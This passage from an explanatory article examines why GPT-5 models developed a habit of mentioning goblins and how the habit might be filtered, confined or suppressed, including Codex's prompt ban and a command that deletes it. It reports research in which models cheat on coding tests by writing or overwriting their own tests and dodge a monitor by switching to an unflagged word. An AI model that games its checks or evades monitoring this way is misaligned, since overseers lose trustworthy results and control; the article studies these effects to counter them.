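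The developer then has to drop the example, which loses its correct advice, or rewrite it. The whole sentence needs rewriting, for instance as "your browser has saved last week's page". Changing only the noun gives "a small nuisance in your browser is hoarding last week's page", which keeps the joke. If the company uses its own model to rewrite the examples, that model may add more creatures.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a set of 100,000 examples includes 1,000 with a word from OpenAI's list, and the creature is a tic in 700 of them. Another 100 examples make the same sort of joke with a creature that isn't on the list. Suppose also that the relevance check correctly flags 90% of the tics that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate mentions.

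| | Word search only | Word search and relevance check |
|---|---|---|
| Tics removed | 700 | 630 |
| Legitimate examples wrongly removed | 300 | 30 |
| Tics wrongly kept, word on the list | 0 | 70 |
| Tics wrongly kept, word not on the list | 100 | 100 |

The cruder filter leaves fewer tics, but it also removes 300 good examples. These are a small share of a set of 100,000, but they could include nearly all the examples about fantasy games and urban wildlife.

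Filtering training data can skew what remains, as OpenAI found when it removed explicit pictures from the data for its image generator DALL·E 2. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the unfiltered model drew more men than women when asked for "a ceo", and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the filter had removed more pictures of women because the original data showed them in sexualised contexts more often. A creature filter could similarly remove a lot of harmless playful writing, especially if it ignores whether the creatures are relevant to the text.

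### Frogs, dragons and haunted printers

OpenAI exempted frogs because most mentions of them were legitimate, but it doesn't say how many. Suppose the same 100,000 examples include 400 with frogs, of which 360 are legitimate. Adding "frog" to the plain word search would remove 40 more tics and 360 more good examples, raising the number of wrongly removed examples from 300 to 660. With the relevance check, adding "frog" would remove 36 more tics and 36 more good examples.

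To reach the frog finding, a person or a model at OpenAI must have looked at the mentions in context, because a word count can't distinguish a frog in a biology answer from a frog in a tax answer. The company could therefore judge relevance, at least on a sample, which makes the description on X more believable.

The search also misses jokes of the same kind that don't use a listed word, such as "Your browser is a dragon asleep on last week's page". Adding more creatures to the list wouldn't catch "your printer is haunted", which names no creature. The relevance check doesn't help, because it is applied only to examples the search has found. A developer could instead have a model check every example for whimsical images, but would then have to decide how much whimsy to keep.

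A habit can return if similar behavior stays in the training data. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used perfect labels to remove every rollout where a model had successfully cheated by overwriting the tests for its code. Cheating still broke out in four of ten runs, because the filter left in failed attempts and correct solutions that also contained an attempt. The experiment studied cheating in reinforcement learning, not creature words, but leaving dragon jokes in the data could plausibly preserve the goblin habit in a similar way.

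One alternative is to search for concepts instead of words. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, researchers ran preference data through a model and examined which concepts it represented internally while processing each answer. As a test, they planted goblins in some of the answers. A model trained on this data mentioned goblins out of context in about half of its responses, and the researchers traced the habit to the data and removed it. However, they knew what they had planted, and Goodfire sells the tool. The same methods only partly fixed two faults that nobody had planted, invented web links and flattery in answers to nonsensical physics questions.

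### Traits that pass through a filter

Removing every mention of creatures and every related joke from the training data might not be enough to prevent the habit. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even after researchers have filtered out every explicit reference to the trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with cats. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt to love cats, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences without the prompt about cats, and asked it in 50 different wordings to name its favourite animal.

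The result depended heavily on the training method. After 25,800 sequences, a student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time. A student trained through the smallest possible low-rank adapter, an add-on that allows only very restricted changes to the weights, named it 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference strongly.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. A simplified version of the argument assumes that the teacher got its trait from a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. Let $J$ describe how the model's answers to the number questions respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$, and one training step towards them changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$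 is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever that change affects the answers. This holds whatever the questions are about. But the argument uses the same $J$ for both models, and models with different starting weights have different $J$s.

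This fits the original finding, recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. Later work found that unrelated models can pass on a preference, but usually a very weak one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo trained many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their original text in a different order, 19% of students exceeded the control group, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

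Successive GPT-5 models are presumably more closely related than that, though OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't say how much GPT-5.5 shares with GPT-5.4. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examined two variants of one small open model. A pattern of internal activity that represented a trait in one variant also helped predict what the other wrote under the influence of that trait, though it helped less with filtered numbers than with ordinary text.

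The closest test of OpenAI's word filter is one by Dubiński and colleagues, who applied a similar filter to ordinary answers, which also make up most of OpenAI's examples. They trained a model to count letters and had it answer everyday requests. They then removed every example with words related to letter counting or spelling and trained a fresh copy on the remaining 11,000. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only one type of layer in both models. A copy trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%, so a good part of the skill got through the filter.

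Filtering with a relevance judge may not stop a preference from passing to the student. Feng and colleagues also studied a set-up in which the teacher favours something, such as the United Kingdom, while answering ordinary requests. A model judge is given the target and instructed to flag even subtle signs of it. Students trained on the filtered answers still picked up the preference. In this case, though, people and models who read those answers could often find traces that the filter had missed.

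The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the system prompt used in training, the student named a wolf in 50.4% of its answers. That fell to 19.9% with a prompt naming ChatGPT and to 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. (The title refers to low-rank adapters, which they thought were necessary for the effect, but Feng and colleagues showed that they aren't.) In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), only one of four models meaningfully picked up a simple preference that a prompt had given the teacher, and a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans", didn't transfer.

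### How far this applies to goblins

A verbal tic is a simple trait, more like a love of cats than a belief about AI, so it should be among the traits that transfer most easily. Feng and colleagues also found behaviour much like a tic in many of their student models, which failed to name the animal when asked for a favourite in one word but mentioned it in answers to everyday questions.

On the other hand, the teachers in most of these experiments had the trait in every conversation and wrote all of the student's examples. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins in only some of their answers, and its fine-tuning data probably comes from many sources. Any effect that remains after filtering is therefore probably small compared with the effect of training on answers that mention goblins. This is a judgement, but OpenAI could measure the remaining effect by taking answers from a goblin-prone model,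 deleting every one that mentions a creature, training a fresh copy on the rest and counting how often it mentions goblins.

If the hidden part turned out to be large, OpenAI could filter by origin and discard everything written under the Nerdy prompt, or by models trained with the Nerdy reward, whether or not it mentions a creature. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* gives some evidence for this approach. It examines an open model that had learned from preference data to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of 378,000 examples and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. The data came from 20 models, and leaving out everything from the worst four cut it by 84% without lowering the model's score on a maths test. Swapping the better and worse answers in the 30,000 examples cut it by 78% but slightly lowered the maths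 score. OpenAI could make a similar swap by keeping the goblin answer in the preference data but marking the plain answer as better.

Developers can also check what a filter has left behind. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the system prompt that would make a given set of answers most probable. Given only sets of numbers, the method recovered a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded even when a student trained on the same numbers had picked up no preference, so finding such a prompt doesn't prove that the data would do harm. But if a search through the examples left after OpenAI's filtering produced a prompt for a playful, nerdy mentor, the company would know that it had removed the goblins and kept much of the accompanying style.

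## Training a style without letting it spread

OpenAI reduced goblin mentions partly by giving up the playful style that produced them. A company that wanted to keep a personality like Nerdy would have to train it so that its habits appear only when a user selects that personality. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, mostly on small open models. OpenAI has not said it uses any of them.

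### Why training under one prompt reaches the others

All of ChatGPT's personalities share one set of weights. Suppose the tendency to write "goblin" depends on two of them: $s$, which affects every answer, and $n$, which affects only answers under the Nerdy prompt. The log-odds of a goblin (the logarithm of its odds) are $as + bn$ under Nerdy and $as$ everywhere else, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed strengths. Training that favours goblins under Nerdy raises each weight in proportion to its effect there, so $s$ grows by $\eta a$ and $n$ by $\eta b$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The log-odds then rise by $\eta(a^2+b^2)$ under Nerdy and by $\eta a^2$ elsewhere. The share of the rise that spreads is

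$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, half of the rise spreads to ordinary conversations. Training that multiplies the odds of a goblin mention by 55 under the Nerdy prompt then multiplies them by about 7 in ordinary conversations. If $b$ is three times $a$, a tenth of the rise spreads, and the odds in ordinary conversations grow by a factor of 1.5. Training under the Nerdy prompt never scores answers from ordinary conversations, so nothing pushes $s$ back down.

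OpenAI's figures put this share close to 100% in its training samples but at about 13% in ChatGPT, going by the increases under Nerdy and Default. Neither number means much by itself, because a real model has billions of weights that don't divide neatly into two kinds. But the formula suggests that a style won't spread if its prompt has little in common with ordinary use.

### Goblins under 15 prompts

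*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, which Jiachen Zhao and three colleagues published in October 2026, tests a version of this idea. The researchers propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant users get without a system prompt, and that this persona influences answers under every other prompt. If so, training under a prompt close to the default should change the shared persona and affect answers under many other prompts, while training under a very different prompt should have mostly local effects.

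The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the answers described earlier, which all mention a goblin. Each fine-tuned model's training examples all had the same system prompt. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to personas such as an angel, an amnesiac and a competitor, and one was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The researchers did the same for three other habits: shorter reasoning, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and cheating on coding tests. With 15 prompts for each habit and two base models, that made 120 fine-tuned models.

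They then tested each model on new questions, under its training prompt and under others. Their measure of how well a habit stays in place, which they call narrowness, is

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} B_i$$

Here $B_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the habit under the training prompt, and $B_1$ to $B_m$ are the rates under the other prompts, excluding any that contain a request for the habit. Qwen3-4B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. Training under the Nerdy sentence gave a narrowness of 61.9 points, and the habit barely spread to the other prompts.

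To measure how far a prompt is from the default, the researchers ran 10,000 passages of web text through the untrained model, once with the prompt and once without any. They averaged the model's internal activity at the end of each passage and compared the directions of the two averages:

$$d = 1 - \cos(\mu_{\text{prompt}}, \mu_{\text{default}})$$

They averaged this distance over the model's middle layers. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring those figures suggests distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. The distance would help a developer compare two candidate prompts, but as the researchers say, it can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

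They also tested which positions in the input trigger the habit. In a trained model, they replaced the internal activity at certain positions with the untrained model's activity and counted the goblin mentions again. In models with narrow habits, doing this at the system prompt removed many of the mentions. In the model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, it had little effect there, but was effective at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That marker appears in every conversation, whatever the system prompt, so a habit could plausibly spread through it.

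### When a model already has some goblins

The habit behaved differently if the model had learned it once before. In the first stage of another experiment, the researchers trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt. In the second, they trained it on goblin answers under a persona prompt. The figures are averages over three personas:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
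|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% was already there after the first stage, but the persona training still raised mentions under other prompts by 21.6 points. On its own, persona training left them at 0.4%.

The contrast is smaller in relative terms. The rise from 46.4% to 68.0% multiplies the odds of a goblin by about 2.5. If an untrained model mentioned goblins in one of every 600 answers, the same increase in odds would bring the rate to 0.4%. Persona training might therefore have spread about as much in both cases, but visibly only where goblins were already common. A test with two different habits is less open to this objection. After goblin training with no system prompt, agreement with wrong answers became harder to confine to its own prompt, and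 its narrowness fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

The researchers also moved the Nerdy sentence closer to the default directly, by using web text without goblins to train the model to answer under it as it would with no prompt. This cut the distance by 94%. When they then taught the model to cheat on coding tests under the Nerdy prompt, the cheating spread completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. For goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. So distance matters, but something else kept the goblin habit mostly confined to the Nerdy prompt, and the paper doesn't identify it.

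These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's account, because goblins learned under a Nerdy prompt stayed confined to it in the experiment but spread beyond it in OpenAI's models. The two-stage result could explain the difference. If reused rollouts brought goblins into one round of OpenAI's training without the Nerdy prompt, that round could have served as the first stage, and later Nerdy training would have added goblins everywhere. A tendency inherited from older models, such as the one Ace Linguist found in chats with GPT-4o, would have had a similar effect.

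This remains a conjecture. The goblin tests all trained models to imitate examples that each contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI attributes the habit to a reinforcement learning reward that only tended to favour goblins. The experiments also trained small adapters on small models and used one sentence of a longer prompt. The paper does include a reinforcement learning experiment, in which cheating learned under an expert-programmer prompt spread to every prompt tested, but that experiment did not involve goblins or a playful persona.

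### Holding the default persona in place

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a developer can try to keep that persona fixed while training another. The researchers call their method persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the error that fine-tuning tries to reduce:

$$L = L_{\text{persona}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} D_{\text{KL}}(P_x \,\|\, Q_x)$$

Here $L_{\text{persona}}$ is the ordinary training error on examples under the persona prompt. For each of $N$ user messages $x$, $P_x$ is the probabilities the original model gives to possible answers when there is no system prompt, and $Q_x$ is the same for the model in training. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. This term penalizes any change in the model's answers without a system prompt, but not changes under the persona prompt.

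Suppose the original model mentions a goblin in 0.1% of ordinary answers. If that rises to 40%, the penalty for this one choice is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.4} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.6} \approx 0.50$$

It is zero if the rate stays at 0.1%, however many goblins appear under the persona prompt.

The researchers tried this in the hardest case, goblin training under the generic helpful-assistant prompt. For Qwen3-4B, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, with mentions under other prompts falling from 50.5% to 6.1%. The penalty reduced mentions even under prompts that it never used, which is good evidence for a shared persona. It worked less well on cheating learned by imitation, which still appeared in 24.5% of Llama's answers under other prompts, down from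 87.1%.

A simpler version needs no change to the training formula. The developer has the original model answer questions with no system prompt and mixes those answers into the training data. This cut goblin mentions under other prompts to 4.0% for Qwen and 5.4% for Llama. OpenAI already trains on its models' own answers, so it would not have to build much, but the answers would have to come from a model without the habit.

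Users who chose Nerdy saw most of the goblins, and confining the habit to that personality would not have helped them, because the method leaves a habit intact under its own prompt. OpenAI would still have needed a better rubric for them. It would also have had to stop reusing Nerdy answers in ordinary training, because those answers would teach the habit to the default persona directly.

A company would want the effects of some training to spread. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well outside the areas used for training. A penalty that kept the default persona from changing during that training could block the improvement, so it should apply only during the part that teaches a style.

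### Cheating and lost accuracy in reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Persona Hierarchy reverses the order of the two models in the divergence. In the goblin example, reversing the order raises the penalty from 0.50 to about 2.1, because the reversed divergence penalizes answers that were once rare and have become common. The paper gives the penalty a weight of 0.05.

They tested it on programming problems with a loophole. The reward accepted any solution that passed a test function, and the model could write that function itself. Qwen3-4B trained under a prompt that called it an expert Python programmer. One comparison used the ordinary divergence penalty, which limits drift under the training prompt itself. Another used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly asks the model to exploit the loophole and the developer removes that request afterwards. The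 results are averages of three runs:

| Method | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No safeguard | 45.4% | 43.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary divergence penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 23.3% |
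| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating as well as persona-preserving regularization did, but it also prevented most of the learning. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy rose by 2.7 points with the ordinary penalty and by 6.2 with the new method. These accuracy figures are rough, because there were only 150 test problems and results differed by several points between runs, but the fall in cheating is far too large to be noise.

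The cheating also vanished under the programmer prompt, which is odd because the penalty did not apply there. The researchers suggest that the model has to find an exploit before a reward can reinforce it, and that protecting the default persona makes the model less likely to find one. Even if they are right, the method might still work for teaching a playful style, because the Nerdy prompt asks for playfulness, so playful answers would appear from the start and the reward could reinforce them. Nobody has published a test of the method on a style learned from rewards.

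### Asking for the habit during training

Inoculation prompting did badly in that table, but it has a longer record than the newer method, especially in fine-tuning by imitation. *Inoculation prompting*, a post announcing the two original papers of 2025, describes a case where every program in the training data cheats by hard-coding the answers needed to pass its tests. The developer adds a request for that behaviour to each training example, which makes the trained model less likely to cheat when it isn't asked to.

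OpenAI could add "use goblin metaphors" to the prompt of every training example that contains one. If mentioning a goblin is again treated as a single yes-or-no choice with probability $p$, training on a goblin answer pushes up the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$. If the model would mention a goblin only once in 1,000 answers, the push is 0.999. If the added request has already raised $p$ to 0.9, the push is 0.1. The model can still learn the example's correct advice about clearing a browser cache, but it has much less to learn about goblins. A company could therefore keep some of the examples that a creature filter would delete.

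The AI company Anthropic reports that an effective request is difficult to choose in advance, and that more passes through the training data weakened the method's effect in some cases. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, report that Anthropic still used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A playful style creates a further difficulty, because the same answers contain both the good trait and the bad one. If every playful answer carries a request for goblins, the model may tie the playfulness to that request as well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studied six problems of this kind. In one, a small model learned from French answers in capital letters, and the aim was to keep the French and drop the capitals. The researchers set aside the 5% of examples that had only the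 wanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and gave them varied ordinary prompts. All the other examples carried the request for the unwanted trait. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with plain inoculation.

Leaving examples with the unwanted trait in the clean group made the trait noticeably more common in the trained model, while adding the request for the trait to clean examples did little harm. So a company unsure whether a pigeon in an answer is a tic should treat it as one and add the request. If it were using a filter that deletes examples, it might instead keep the answer unchanged.

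Inoculation leaves the habit in the model, where some prompts can still bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models were inoculated while training on data that would otherwise have led them to identify as Hitler. They never did so without a system prompt, but did in 90% of answers with the inoculation prompt, and close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of a suppressed behaviour when the internal activity it produced in the model was closer to that produced by the inoculation prompt.

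In the goblin case, this is mostly harmless, because someone who asks for goblin metaphors should get them. It is more awkward when a user asks for a witty explanation of a tax form, since that request may be close enough to bring the metaphors back.

### Routing a habit into removable neurons

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from an answer. In the version described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, published in October 2026, the developer freezes the original model and adds two small groups of artificial neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to throw away. A monitor then examines each rollout:

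- If the monitor flags the rollout, training updates only the disposable neurons, with a push twice the usual size.
- If it doesn't, training updates both groups.
- On some further tasks, called anchor tasks, the disposable neurons are switched off and only the others learn. This prepares the model to work without them.

After training, the developer deletes the disposable neurons, which may also remove the habit. The monitor never changes a rollout's reward, so the model gets no extra reward for a form of the habit that the monitor misses.

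The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game in which the model could edit its own test. The monitor detected only one way of cheating. When the researchers subtracted reward for flagged answers, the model stopped cheating that way but cheated another way in about 26% of its attempts. With gradient routing, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and its success rate on an honest version of the game rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. Inoculation prompting did just as well when only half of the questions allowed cheating, which is a reason not to judge it by the programming results alone.

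A smaller experiment resembles the goblin problem more closely. A tiny model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor recognised all of them except "indeed". Penalising flagged answers made the model switch to "indeed". Gradient routing suppressed the filler words without teaching the model to prefer "indeed". By analogy, gradient routing with a monitor that searches for OpenAI's six creature words might also remove some mentions of unlisted creatures such as kobolds, if the disposable neurons learn whimsical creatures in general. But this generalisation isn't guaranteed. In a similar task about addition, when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't recognise, the trained model used filler words about 60% of the time.

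Unflagged answers train both groups of neurons, so deleting one group can remove things worth keeping. On the intended task, the method often did worse than a simple penalty, and without anchor tasks, performance on two of the six toy problems fell to nearly zero. Africa and Holmes found a similar loss when they compared gradient routing with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' inoculation method on programming problems. With Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gradient routing reduced hard-coded answers to 2.3%, compared with 5.3% for inoculation, but the model wrote correct code only 32.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% with inoculation.

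A company that wanted to keep Nerdy could instead send everything learned under the Nerdy prompt to the extra neurons and switch them on only for users who chose that personality. Other users would then get a model whose remaining weights had never learned from a Nerdy reward. The researchers didn't test this. The company would also have to run two versions of its model, one of them for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses.

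## The ban in Codex's instructions and the command that removes it

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit, and employees who tested the model in Codex found that it still had the habit. OpenAI then added a line to Codex's instructions to "mitigate" the problem. Changing the instructions takes a text edit instead of a training run, and the change applies from the next session on.

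OpenAI could change the prompt for Codex alone, but it had no separate Codex model to retrain. Although some earlier GPT-5 models had special Codex versions, Romain Huet of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained in April that the company had merged the two lines with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which lets developers send requests directly to a model, all use the same GPT-5.5.

### What the line forbids

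Willison quotes the line as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The only exception is for mentions that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

The six creatures named in the ban are the tic words from OpenAI's investigation, in the same order. OpenAI found the last four only by searching further in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, so it probably wrote the ban, or at least this version of it, after that search.

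The words "other animals or creatures" extend the ban well beyond the listed names. They cover dragons, kobolds and even frogs, mentions of which OpenAI had judged mostly legitimate. The model can infer which creatures the phrase covers, whereas a filter that searches training data for words needs a list of every name. The ban still allows jokes that don't mention a creature, such as calling a printer haunted.

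A ban on mentioning any creature needs an exception in programming, because some programming terms contain creature names. A "zombie process" is a program that has finished but still occupies a place in the computer's list of running programs, and a "canary release" is a new version that a company tries on a few users first. If someone asks why a server can't start any more programs, zombie processes may be the correct answer. It is less clear whether the exception covers suggesting a canary release to a user who would benefit from one but hasn't asked about it. The exception is worded narrowly, so a model that follows it strictly is more likely to leave out a useful mention than to include a doubtful one.

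### Twice in the prompt, four times in the file

News reports disagreed about how often the ban appears. Ars Technica counted it twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. Business Insider counted it four times in the code, in an article reposted in Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026).

Codex stores its models' instructions in a file called `models.json`, where the entry for GPT-5.5 contains the ban four times. The entry has two forms of the prompt, and each includes the ban twice. `base_instructions` is the complete text, including a description of Codex's personality. `instructions_template` leaves a gap for that description so that Codex can insert the style the user has chosen. Only one form goes into a session's prompt, so that prompt contains the ban twice. Docs.rs has a copy of the file in *lha 1.0.2*, a coding program that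 another developer adapted from Codex, and that copy also has the ban twice in each form.

The prompt's layout suggests that the ban appears twice because Codex has separate lists of rules for the short progress updates it writes while working and the final answer it writes when finished. Both lists contain the ban, along with a rule that the tone must match Codex's personality. The two copies of the ban total 50 words, less than 1.5% of the prompt. Gizmodo instead took the repetition as a sign of how much the ban mattered to OpenAI.

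Neither copy of the ban is in the part of the prompt about editing files. The phrase "never talk about" could cover everything Codex writes, but it less clearly forbids mentioning a goblin in a code comment than in a message to the user.

The prompts for earlier models in the same file don't contain the ban, although GPT-5.4 had plenty of goblins.

GPT-5.5's prompt has several similar rules near the goblin ban. They forbid ending an answer with an "If you want" sentence, using "seam" or "safe-cut" as filler, and praising a plan by comparing it with an obviously worse one. OpenAI would have had no reason to ban "safe-cut" unless a model had been using the term, so the company was evidently using the prompt to suppress several verbal habits, including the goblin references that people found funny.

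### A playful character who can't mention goblins

The same prompt describes Codex as playful and curious, with a "vivid inner life" and a taste for "wry humor" and "unguarded fun". The article that Techflie reposts mentions this inner life just before the creature ban, which it sums up as an order to get out of fairytale land.

The two instructions are compatible, because a model can be funny without mentioning goblins, but they probably work against each other. Codex's description could be making GPT-5.5 mention goblins more often, much as the Nerdy prompt did in ChatGPT. OpenAI hints at this by remarking that Codex is "after all, quite nerdy".

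Codex has a friendly style, which uses the playful description, and a pragmatic one, which instructs the model to avoid "general fluffiness". To test the description's effect, someone could remove the ban, give Codex the same tasks in both styles and count the mentions of creatures. If most of them disappeared in the pragmatic style, OpenAI could have dealt with much of the problem by toning down the description. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. The ban had the advantage of leaving the playful character unchanged.

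The rules for final answers also tell the model to avoid "coined metaphors", which should already exclude phrases like "a goblin in the browser cache". OpenAI apparently didn't think the general rule was enough. It also uses such a metaphor in the prompt itself, warning the model against answering "an older ghost still lingering in the thread", meaning a request that the user has since replaced.

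### Where the ban applied

The ban applies to GPT-5.5 only when the model is given Codex's instructions. This happens in the command-line program and presumably in the extension for code editors, which shares the program's configuration, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*. It can also happen in programs that copy Codex's prompt. LHA's developer, for example, replaced the name "Codex" with "LHA" in the prompt and left the ban in.

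Developers who use GPT-5.5 through the API write their own prompts, so their users get no ban unless the developer adds one. For example, the agents in which Barron Roth, the Google employee, found so many goblins ran on OpenClaw, an agent program separate from Codex. Gizmodo's writer thought they were using "goblin" roughly where a person would write "thingy". A developer with the same problem can copy OpenAI's ban into a prompt, since the text is public.

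ChatGPT has a system prompt of its own, and OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't mention a similar line there.

### What OpenAI's staff said

The line was already in Codex's public code on GitHub, but it drew wide attention only on 28 April. In the days before, some users had posted screenshots of GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins. Now people on X began to joke about a "goblin mode" that users could switch on and off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined in, writing that Codex was having a "goblin moment".

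Nick Pash came closest to explaining the line that day, when he told Roth that the goblins were "one of the reasons" for it. He didn't name the others. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment that night and got no reply. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures might be canary words, which a company plants in a prompt to detect attempts to manipulate the model, but thought such words would be more random. In its post the next day, OpenAI said it added the line because of the goblin habit and gave no other reason.

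### The command, step by step

The post also included a command for users who wanted to "let the creatures run free in Codex". They paste it into a terminal, and it does four things:

1. `mktemp` creates an empty temporary file, with a name that starts with `gpt-5.5-instructions` and ends in random characters.
2. `jq`, a program that extracts data from structured files, opens `models_cache.json`, the list of models that Codex has saved on the user's computer. It finds the entry labelled `gpt-5.5` and prints that entry's `base_instructions`.
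3. `grep -vi 'goblins'` goes through the printed text and drops every line that contains "goblins". Normally `grep` keeps the lines that match. The letter `v` reverses this, and `i` makes the search ignore capitals. The remaining lines go into the temporary file.
4. `codex -m gpt-5.5` starts Codex with GPT-5.5, and a further option, `-c`, tells it to use the temporary file as its instructions.

The effect is easy to see in the rules for progress updates. These are three consecutive lines from the original prompt, with the long ones shortened:

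```
- Never praise your plan by contrasting it [...]
- Never talk about goblins, gremlins, [...]
- You provide user updates frequently, every 30s.
```

The edited file has two of them:

```
- Never praise your plan by contrasting it [...]
- You provide user updates frequently, every 30s.
```

The same thing happens in the rules for final answers. The playful description stays, and so does the ghost.

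The saved list stores the whole prompt as one long string, with a code in place of each line break. OpenAI's command runs `jq` with the option `-r`, which turns those codes into real line breaks. Without `-r`, `grep` would receive the entire prompt as one line containing "goblins" and delete all of it.

Even then, Codex wouldn't start with a blank prompt, because the last step runs only if `grep` has found at least one line to keep. If the file is empty, the command stops before that step. The same happens if the saved list has no entry for GPT-5.5.

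### What the command can't do

Deleting whole lines works here because OpenAI put the ban on its own line. If the ban had shared a line with the rule about tone, the command would have deleted both. If OpenAI reworded the ban to say "mythical creatures" instead of "goblins", `grep` would find no matching line, and Codex would start with the ban still in place and no warning to the user.

The command also deletes the whole line, which covers every animal and creature, so a user who removes the ban on goblins removes the ban on pigeons and all the others too. Anyone who wants only the goblins back has to edit the sentence in the temporary file by hand.

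The command works only for GPT-5.5. To use it with another model, a user would have to change the model name both where `jq` looks for the entry and where the command starts Codex. Changing it only in the second place would give the new model a prompt OpenAI wrote for GPT-5.5.

Most importantly, the command leaves the weights unchanged. 9to5Mac describes it as a way to unlock goblin mode, but there is no such mode, and the command adds no request for goblins. It removes a prohibition, after which GPT-5.5 mentions them as often as its training and the rest of the prompt make likely. Suppose that without the ban one message in 50 contains a goblin. The chance of seeing at least one in a session of 20 messages is then

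$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

Two sessions out of three would have no goblins at all, and a user might well conclude that the command hadn't worked. (The one in 50 is invented. OpenAI hasn't published the rate in Codex with or without the ban.)

### Replacing Codex's instructions for longer

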